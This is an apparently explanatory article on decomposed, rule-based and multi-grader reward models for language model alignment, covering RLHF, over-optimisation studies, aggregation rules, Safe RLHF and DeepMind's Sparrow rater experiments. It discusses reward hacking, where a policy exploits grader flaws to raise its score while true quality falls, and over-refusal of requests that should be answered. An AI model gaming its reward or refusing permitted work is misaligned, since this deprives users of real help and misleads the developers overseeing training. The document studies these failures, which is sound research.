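# Decomposed and rule-based reward models in language model alignment

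## From one preference score to many graders

A decomposed reward is a training score for a language model that a developer computes from several graders, each of which assesses something narrower than which response is better. One grader might check for false statements and another for insults. The more common design, which developers used first, is a single score that represents a person's overall preference. The case for splitting that score rests on faults that developers and other researchers found in it.

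### How a preference becomes a reward

The single score comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that researchers first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) list GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the later models trained with RLHF. Answers in mathematics and code can often be checked automatically. RLHF is used for the many other tasks, where quality is a matter of judgement.

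OpenAI's procedure had three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model, now called the policy, on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model's score for each answer. This last step needed no human labelling, because a reward model trained on a limited set of judgements can score any number of new answers. The policy therefore learns from predictions of what people would choose. Ouyang and colleagues note that the preferences came mostly from their own labellers and researchers, with 40 contractors doing the labelling.

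A preference score is learned from preference judgements, in which a rater compares two or more responses as wholes and picks the best. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed raters pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. Even experts often disagree on such choices, and researchers on that project agreed with each other 73% of the time.

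Most reward models turn choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, treats as the standard case. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the difference between two scores fixes the predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

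Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, that the rater prefers A. A difference of 3 would give 0.95. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the training algorithm adjusts the model more strongly when the penalty is larger.

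Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability at 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. A Bradley-Terry score can therefore rank two responses to a prompt without showing whether either is acceptable. This matters because several decomposed designs need a grader to decide whether a response passes or fails.

Reinforcement learning then does the rest. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drift:

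$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the current policy and π₀ the starting model; β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a response, the logarithm is about 3, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.3 off the reward. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers use to measure how far training has moved the model. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its responses close to those in the reward model's training data. According to Lambert, most implementations still used the penalty in 2026.

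### Reward hacking and the 2022 over-optimisation study

The penalty slows reward hacking but does not stop it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. It happens because the reward measures that quality imperfectly. Studies of reward models usually call it over-optimisation. As Lambert explains, it differs from ordinary overfitting because the score also rises on new prompts.

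In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against a reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with reference ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The researchers also found a flaw that a policy could exploit. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans.

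Mapping the whole curve with human labels would have cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which the policy never received.

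The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues found the pattern under reinforcement learning and also under best-of-*n* sampling, in which a developer generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

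The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. In the best-of-*n* curve, α is the initial gain and β is the rate at which further optimisation reduces it. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose the curve's form using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

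Larger proxies and more training comparisons generally gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance, so its effect resembled early stopping. The authors warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

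The curve turns down partly because of noise: a proxy with random errors rewards some responses only because its errors happen to favour them. However, the well-behaved noise that Gao and colleagues analysed would only slow the gains and could not cause a fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) names the same two suspected causes as most later work, unfamiliar outputs and spurious correlations.

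The gold model was itself a reward model, so the study could not capture any gap between what raters choose and what people want. The policies were GPT-3 models of up to 6 billion parameters, which were not capable of deliberately manipulating a grader, and the authors cautioned that their curves might not hold for policies that were. Retraining the reward model on new outputs helps to a degree. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimisation shrank with each round of retraining, but the gains began to level off after three rounds.

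### Why one score looked inadequate

A policy can exploit the single score partly because so little information goes into it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that an overall preference does not show which fault the rater disliked. A rater who rejects a long answer may have spotted a false sentence, a digression or a missing fact. The reward model receives the same label in each case and must infer the reason from thousands of other comparisons. Raters also find it hard to compare responses reliably when they contain several faults of different kinds.

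The single choice also forces raters to weigh helpfulness against safety, but doesn't record how they did it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers fully and in an organized way. Two raters can agree that the full answer is more helpful and the refusal is safer, yet still pick different winners. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already dealt with this by collecting separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

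*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness data, on harmlessness data and on both, and concluded that joint training creates tension inside the model. The helpfulness models did best on standard tests of helpfulness, but the harmlessness models beat them on harder tests built to catch answers that look helpful but are imprecise or misleading. Each kind of data therefore seems to contain useful information about the other quality, which a developer may lose by separating the two completely.

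The remaining complaint is a practical one, that old comparisons become outdated as safety guidelines change with models and their users. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some annotators, ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no use to people in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means relabelling or collecting new data, whereas developers can edit a written rule directly.

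*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, goes further and calls single scores structurally inadequate. It cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. But a fixed checklist is also a finite set of criteria, so the proof, as the survey words it, applies to fixed checklists at least as much as to single scores.

### Five ways of splitting the judgement

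Designers have divided the work of grading in different ways. In one approach, people judge responses against specific rules, and a reward model learns to detect when a response breaks one. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) applied this to a dialogue agent named Sparrow.

In one approach, annotators mark where each error occurs and what kind it is, and the developer trains a separate reward model for each kind. Wu and colleagues call their version fine-grained RLHF.

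A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about a response, such as "contains a short apology". In the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, a prompted language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

A multi-objective head keeps one reward model but gives it several outputs, each predicting the score for an attribute such as correctness or verbosity. The developer must then choose the weights for combining the scores or fit them to data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores responses on rubric dimensions and fits its weights to preferences.

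A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt. A grader checks the response against each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that because the criteria are ordinary sentences, vague or ambiguous wording affects training.

All five need an aggregation rule, which turns several scores into one number. If a response meets two of three equally weighted criteria, an average gives it 0.67, while a product, or a test that requires every criterion to hold, gives it zero. Averaging therefore lets a policy offset a false statement by being polite.

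### Three claims and a fair test

Supporters claim that splitting the reward gives developers more control over what the policy does and reduces reward hacking. *RubricBench* (2026) gives the usual rationale for the second claim, which is that checkable constraints tie the reward to objective signals and leave the policy less room to exploit it. Sceptics claim that splitting causes error redistribution, meaning that it lowers one kind of error while raising another, with no clear overall gain. The familiar example is over-refusal, in which the policy refuses requests it should have answered, since a policy that refuses more will usually also produce less dangerous text.

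| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More control | Changing one rule or weight shifts the matching behaviour in the intended direction and leaves other behaviour alone | The behaviour does not shift, or unrelated behaviour shifts with it |
| Less reward hacking | Under equal optimisation, true quality peaks later or higher, or falls less | The reward climbs while true quality stalls or falls, as early and as far as under a single score |
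| Error redistribution | One kind of error falls, another rises, and raters see no clear overall improvement | Some errors fall, none of the others rises, and raters prefer the new policy overall |

Assessing "true quality" requires a measure that the policy has not trained against. Researchers use reference judges for this, which are evaluators kept out of training and used only to check whether reward gains are real. A higher score from the training graders does not show that quality improved, because reward hacking also raises that score. Redistribution of errors is also easy to miss, because an evaluation that counts only the errors on the graders' list will miss an increase in any others. The same system can both give developers more control and redistribute errors, as when a developer deliberately accepts more refusals in exchange for fewer dangerous answers.

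A fair test of any of these claims would change only whether the reward is split. The cleanest experiment would take one set of detailed labels, merge them into a single score for one policy and keep them separate for another, then train both with the same prompts, algorithm and amount of computation. Resources need to be equal because Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score by themselves. A group of graders with more parameters or labels could therefore do better even if splitting the reward didn't help.

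The best-known comparisons fall short of this. Mu and colleagues compared rules graded by a language model with a baseline built on human feedback, so both the source and the form of the feedback changed. Wu and colleagues came closer by collecting error labels and preferences from the same workers, with either task taking about six minutes per question. But the error labels described one response per question, while the preferences covered six pairs drawn from four responses. The fine-grained policy also received rewards during an answer, while the other policy received them only at the end, so it is unclear how much of any difference came from separating the errors and how much from locating them.

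## What theory predicts when graders are added together

Most decomposed rewards recombine their graders in a weighted sum. If grader *i* gives response *y* to prompt *x* the score *sᵢ*, and the developer gives that grader the weight *wᵢ*, the reward is:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, s_i(x,y)$$

Simple arithmetic predicts when this sum will be more accurate than a single grader, and when a policy could exploit it.

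### Shared errors and independent errors

Each score combines the true quality on one criterion with an error *eᵢ*. The errors carry through to the reward with the same weights, and their combined variance is:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i e_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \, \rho_{ij} \, \sigma_i \sigma_j$$

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of grader *i*'s error, which measures its typical size, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of graders *i* and *j*. If all *n* graders have weight 1/*n*, the same σ and the same ρ, the variance simplifies to:

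$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If a reward averages ten graders whose errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, the reward's error has a standard deviation of 0.32. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.74, slightly worse than two independent graders would give. Averaging a hundred graders with that correlation would lower it only to 0.71.

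Averaging graders' scores cancels the mistakes peculiar to each grader but keeps the ones they share. A developer who prompts one language model with ten different rules may get ten graders that all overrate long, confident answers, and adding an eleventh rule would not remove that bias.

Correlation also distorts the weights. If two of three equally weighted graders measure politeness, politeness gets two thirds of the total weight. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the variance formula to choose better weights. Its method "whitens" the scores, recombining them so that they no longer correlate.

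Whitening can give a grader a negative effective weight when two graders are nearly identical. If their scores correlate at 0.9 and the developer gives them weights of 2 and 1, one standard form of whitening leaves the lower-weighted grader with an effective weight of about −0.5, so the policy is rewarded for scoring lower on it. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) derived the conditions under which this happens and found that training did lower the reward with the smaller weight. In its tests on tool calling, with three or four correlated rewards, whitening raised the training reward in every run but did not improve accuracy on held-out tasks. With four rewards, accuracy was about 0.03 lower, though that figure comes from only two runs.

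The paper does not establish why. One possibility is that whitening removes correlation between scores, including the correlation that arises when graders rightly agree that a response is good. The variance formula uses the correlation between errors, which a developer can estimate only with trusted labels.

### Why average accuracy understates the risk

These standard deviations describe responses picked at random, but training favours the responses that score highest. Suppose a developer generates 100 responses of equal true quality and keeps the one with the best score. That response scores highest only because of grader error. If the errors are normally distributed, its error will average about 2.5 standard deviations, which is 0.8 for the ten independent graders and 1.9 for the correlated ones.

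In practice, some responses are better than others, so selection favors both higher quality and grader error in a response's favor. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, error makes up about 9% of the selected response's apparent advantage with independent graders and 35% with correlated ones. True quality still rises in both cases, which fits Gao and colleagues' conclusion that well-behaved noise slows progress without reversing it.

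Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If the graders overrate one kind of response by 5 points, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 responses, the average error rises by only 0.0005. An accuracy test on a few thousand ordinary responses could easily miss this flaw, but a policy that finds this kind of response in training can then produce it every time. Extra graders help only if some of them do not share the flaw.

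### How easy criteria offset a critical one

A weighted sum can score the worse response higher even when every grader is right. This happens through compensation, where points for easy criteria make up for missing a critical one. For example, a medical rubric might give weight 4 to telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and weight 1 to each of six easy criteria, such as a reminder to rest. A response that meets only the six easy criteria scores 6/10, while one that gives only the ambulance advice scores 4/10.

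*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which also reports the problem in trained medical models, explains why training would favour responses like A. When scores are summed, each criterion adds a fixed share of the reward, however hard it is to meet. In the example, raising the chance of meeting the critical criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.04 to the expected reward. Raising the chance of meeting one easy criterion by 40 points adds the same amount and may be far easier to learn. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective and does not claim to prove where training will end up.

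*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related point using an economic model in which an agent divides its effort among several dimensions of quality. Improving some of them, such as formatting, takes little effort, while improving factual accuracy takes a lot. Depending on how quickly effort produces results, the agent may neglect a dimension or abandon it entirely.

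Raising the critical criterion's weight to 7 would make B beat A by 0.54 to 0.46, but the developer would have to keep that weight above the combined weight of all the other criteria. This method can't work for two critical criteria, because they can't both outweigh everything else.

A sum also doesn't account for criteria that depend on others. For example, a response that gives the correct dose of the wrong drug would still earn credit for the dose. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes mapping these dependencies for each prompt and adjusting the scores before adding them.

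### Other ways to combine the same scores

Multiplying the scores is the simplest alternative to adding them. With yes-or-no verdicts, both A and B would score zero, and the policy would learn nothing about which is better. Many graders give partial scores instead. In this example, they give 0.9 to a criterion that a response clearly meets and 0.1 to one that it misses. Response C is mediocre and scores 0.55 on each of the seven criteria.

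| Rule | A: easy criteria only | B: critical criterion only | C: mediocre throughout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.55 | A |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | C |
| Plain product | 0.053 | 0.0000009 | 0.015 | A |
| Sum of log-sigmoid scores | −2.9 | −13.9 | −4.2 | A |
| Best average on easy criteria, if the critical score is at least 0.5 | Excluded | 0.10 | 0.55 | C |
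| All seven scores at least 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its share of the total weight and multiplies the results. Low scores lower the result more than they do in a sum, so C overtakes A, but A still beats B. The plain product ignores the weights, so failing the critical criterion lowers the result no more than failing an easy one, and A wins. Multiplication alone therefore does not prevent a response that fails a critical criterion from winning.

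Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a related rule from probability. They call a response good on a property if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they look for responses that are good on every property. With Bradley-Terry reward models, the matching reward is:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x))}}$$

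Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on property *i*. Adding the terms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the rule ranks A, B and C in the same order as the plain product. In the paper's example, one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total, so training on that total would not favour either. The transformed reward favours the balanced response, because the product of its probabilities is about 1.8 times as large.

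The transformation also reduces the gain from improving a response that is already good. With the KL penalty's strength set to 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it about ten times as probable under raw scores, but only 1.01 times as probable under transformed ones. This matters because a reward model is unlikely to distinguish such responses reliably.

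Wang and colleagues set priorities through the reference responses rather than weights. Lowering the reference scores for the six easy criteria by one point would put C ahead of A, because C would then have little left to gain on them. Their derivation assumes that judgements on different properties are independent of one another for a given prompt and response. If two properties each have a 0.9 probability of holding, the chance that both hold is 0.81 under independence but 0.9 if the judgements always agree.

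The team tested the rule by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, using a 220-million-parameter reward model for each quality. The baseline was the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. The transformed sum did better at every strength of the KL penalty. When the trained model stayed close to the starting model, there was little reward hacking, and the researchers attribute the improvement to the better combination of the two scores. When it moved further away, the gap grew because reward hacking hurt the baseline more. The evaluator was a larger reward model that the team didn't use to train the PaLM 2 model, but it had learned from the same preference dataset as the training graders, so it may have shared some of their errors.

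Rewarding a response only when it meets every criterion prevents a high score on one from making up for failure on another, but it gives the policy little guidance. With seven criteria, if the policy meets each of the first six half the time, independently, meeting the seventh changes the reward in only one case in 64. Grader errors also add up. If each of the seven graders wrongly fails a good response 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, a flawless response will score zero about 30% of the time.

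*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise: a group of criteria earns its weight only if all of them hold, and the reward is the sum across groups. Suppose the developer groups the ambulance advice with three easy criteria, for a total weight of 7, and puts the other three criteria in a second group. Response A now earns 0.3 instead of 0.6, but it still wins because B earns nothing. Passing one group can still make up for failing another.

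### Safe RLHF and hard constraints

Using a hard constraint means maximising one score while keeping another within a limit. In the table, the constraint excludes A, however well A does on the easy criteria. *Safe RLHF* treats harm this way. It trains one reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, whose score should be positive for harmful responses. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so it also trains the cost model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which set zero at the boundary between the two.

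The original aim was that no response should have a positive cost. The researchers considered this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

Changing *d* makes the limit stricter or looser. During training, the algorithm multiplies the cost by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward. λ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't, so the constraint works as a weighted sum with an automatically adjusted weight.

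The researchers compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Very high and very low fixed weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Moderate weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labellers. The constraint can't explain the whole drop, because from the second round the team added prompts from red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers.

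In another of their experiments, which bears more directly on splitting, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference between responses from the first round. They agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. This is good evidence for collecting separate labels, but weaker evidence for splitting the reward itself, since the Safe RLHF policy also benefited from the safe-or-unsafe labels and the adjustable weight.

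Limiting the average cost allows another form of compensation, in which very safe responses offset harmful ones. Three responses with costs of −3, −3 and 5 have an average cost of −0.33 and meet a limit of zero, although the third is harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In that paper's runs, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training. The paper's own method prevents this compensation by counting negative costs as zero, and it left only a few unsafe responses per batch.

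*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and replaces that limit with a constraint that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs as well as their average. All these methods rely on a cost model to measure harm, so an error in that model can still let harmful responses through.

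### Attributes that no grader covers

No rule for combining graders can protect a quality that none of them measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so improving some attributes eventually means lowering others. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

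Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system optimises only revenue and engagement, which both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. The total value starts at 16. As the system moves resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The system's score rises throughout, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though that score measures revenue and engagement perfectly.

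A second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall low enough, whichever attributes the objective includes. It applies when pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually makes the state impossible or undesirable. Under some further technical conditions, diminishing returns on each attribute are enough to ensure this.

The theorem assumes a fixed objective, optimisation carried to its limit and attributes that all compete for resources. Developers usually stop training a language model long before that limit, and the qualities of an answer don't always compete, since a more accurate answer is often more useful too. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the danger of heavy optimisation than to the outcome of any particular training run.

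Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which an incomplete objective does help. If the objective covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and the robot doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the objective's score also improve the total value. The person must revise the objective before conditions change too much. This favours rewards that developers can edit quickly, an advantage that supporters claim for written rules.

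*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) brings back the single preference score. It points out that rebalancing a rubric's criteria cannot recover a quality the rubric lacks, but an overall preference may reflect that quality. The method subtracts the part of the preference score that the rubric explains and adds the remainder as an extra grader. The remainder also contains the preference model's errors, so this helps only if that model has learned something about the missing quality.

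### When a reward is hackable

The recommendation example raises the question of which imperfect rewards are safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing *J* for a policy's expected total reward, this means that there are policies π and π′ for which:

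$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. This proxy sometimes scores unequal outcomes as equal, but it never reverses their order.

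That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, over all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The same result holds for nearly optimal policies alone.

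Language models sample their words at random, so the result is relevant to them. A weighted sum of graders is still a single reward function, and so is a product. Splitting the judgement among graders can make reversals rarer or less harmful, but it cannot rule them out unless the combined score ranks policies perfectly.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that this proof needs an extra condition, which excludes only unusual cases, and confirmed the result for random policies in a different way. However, the proof constructs the safe proxy from the true reward, which developers don't have.

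The definition is deliberately strict, so a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never produce those policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proofs also cover only environments with a finite number of states and actions.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a starting policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting one. On this definition, a combined score can agree well with human judgement before training, and training on it can still make the model worse.

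### What remains to be measured

The theory does not determine how strongly the errors of real graders correlate. Measuring this requires trusted labels for each criterion, on responses from both the starting model and the trained policy, because training favours responses on which the graders err together. Researchers also need to find out which attributes real rule lists omit, which requires letting evaluators object to anything in a response.

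## Specific rules against one general rule: Sparrow and related rating experiments

One argument for splitting a judgement is that people and models answer narrow questions more reliably than broad ones. DeepMind tested this in 2022 while building Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answers factual questions and can search Google for evidence. Raters judged whether the agent had broken specific written rules, and the researchers compared these answers with judgements on one general rule about harm.

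### How Sparrow's raters and graders worked

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with a prompt that demonstrated good conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* lists 23 rules for it:

| Area | Rules | Example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | Make no harmful generalisations about groups |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | Make no threats |
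| Posing as human | 4 | Do not claim to have a body |
| Misinformation | 7 | Offer no financial advice |
| Helpfulness | 4 | Stay on topic |
| General harm | 1 | Say nothing that could be considered harmful |

The researchers based the rules about harmful language on published work and consulted a legal expert about medical, legal and financial advice. They kept each rule short and self-contained, so that a rater could apply it without knowing the others. They did not try to make the list complete, and they added the general harm rule only for their experiment.

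Violations were rare in ordinary conversation, so the team asked people to provoke them. In a task called adversarial probing, a participant saw one rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and then judged whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these dialogues. In another task, raters read an unfinished dialogue and chose the best of several ways to continue it. These choices, combined with data from an earlier project, gave the team about 73,000 comparisons.

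DeepMind trained separate graders on the two kinds of data. The rule grader is a single classifier that reads a dialogue followed by one of the rules and predicts whether a rater would say the agent followed it. Because the rule comes last, the classifier can score all 23 rules while processing the dialogue only once. This saves compute, but the 23 scores are likely to share some of the classifier's errors.

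The other grader is a Bradley-Terry preference model. Raters could mark every option as bad, in which case training treated an imaginary option with a score of zero as the winner. This gave the preference score a rough zero point, which Bradley-Terry scores otherwise lack.

### Combining the rule scores

DeepMind combined the scores in two different ways. When Sparrow answers a user, it can generate eight candidate responses and show the one with the highest combined score, a step called reranking. If *r* is a response's preference score, *r̄* the average preference score on a validation set, and *pᵢ* the estimated probability that the response follows rule *i*, the combined score is:

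$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}} \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer the response to an average one. The rest is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

With 23 rules, each one has only a small effect on this mean. Suppose response A is one point above average on preference, follows each of 22 rules with probability 0.98, and follows the last with probability only 0.1. Response B is average on preference and follows each of the 23 rules with probability 0.98. A scores 0.73 × 0.89, or 0.65, and B scores 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49, so Sparrow would show A even though it probably breaks a rule. A would score higher than B unless its probability of following the last rule fell below about 0.0002. Without the exponent 1/*n*, B would score 0.31 and A would score 0.05.

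During reinforcement learning, the reward was a sum:

$$R = \tilde r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde p_i - \text{penalties for length and bad formatting}$$

The tildes show that DeepMind rescaled each score by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation, because the preference and rule models produce scores on different scales.

Rescaling also changes how much a violation lowers the reward. Suppose the rule scores are close to 0 or 1 and each is scaled separately, as the formula implies. If a quarter of responses break a rule, a violation lowers the reward by about 0.10 standard deviations of the preference score. If only 1% break it, the reduction is about 0.44, because a violation is then many more standard deviations from the mean rule score. In both cases, a moderately more appealing response can make up for a violation.

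### The controlled comparison of rules

To compare specific rules with a general one, DeepMind collected 1,078 dialogues with the prompted Chinchilla model, before any of the training described above. In 538 of them, participants tried to make the model break one named rule. In the rest, they tried to make it break the general harm rule, and the instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged the dialogues against all the rules. For each dialogue, two people judged each rule, and no one judged more than five rules.

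Assigning participants a specific rule helped them find violations of it. For example, they were more likely to get the model to give financial advice when assigned the rule against it than when financial advice was one item on a list of possible harms. Developers can use this method to collect data on a weakness that their existing data covers poorly.

The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

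$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if raters' answers were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. *Tiny Moves* (2026) notes that one reason to use alpha is that it extends naturally to more than two raters.

For a fair comparison, the team merged the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether the agent had broken any of them. Alpha was 0.53 for this verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general harm rule on the same dialogues (0.29 to 0.46). If raters find violations in 20% of dialogues, they would disagree by chance on 32% of them. They would then disagree on 15% at an alpha of 0.53 and on 20% at an alpha of 0.37.

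Several features of the merged verdict may have raised its agreement score. Two raters count as agreeing if one sees an insult and the other a stereotype. Nobody judged more than five rules for a dialogue, so each merged verdict probably combined several people's judgments, whereas a verdict on general harm could come from one person. The chance correction also depends on how common violations are. If raters found some specific violation in 40% of dialogues, an alpha of 0.53 would mean that they disagreed on 23%, which is more disputed labels than in the example above.

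Agreement also varied widely between rules. It was low for subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions, and in the middle of the range for the general harm rule. A specific rule can therefore still be hard to apply. Agreement on overall preference was only moderate, with an alpha of 0.44 when raters chose among three responses, although they were judging different dialogues.

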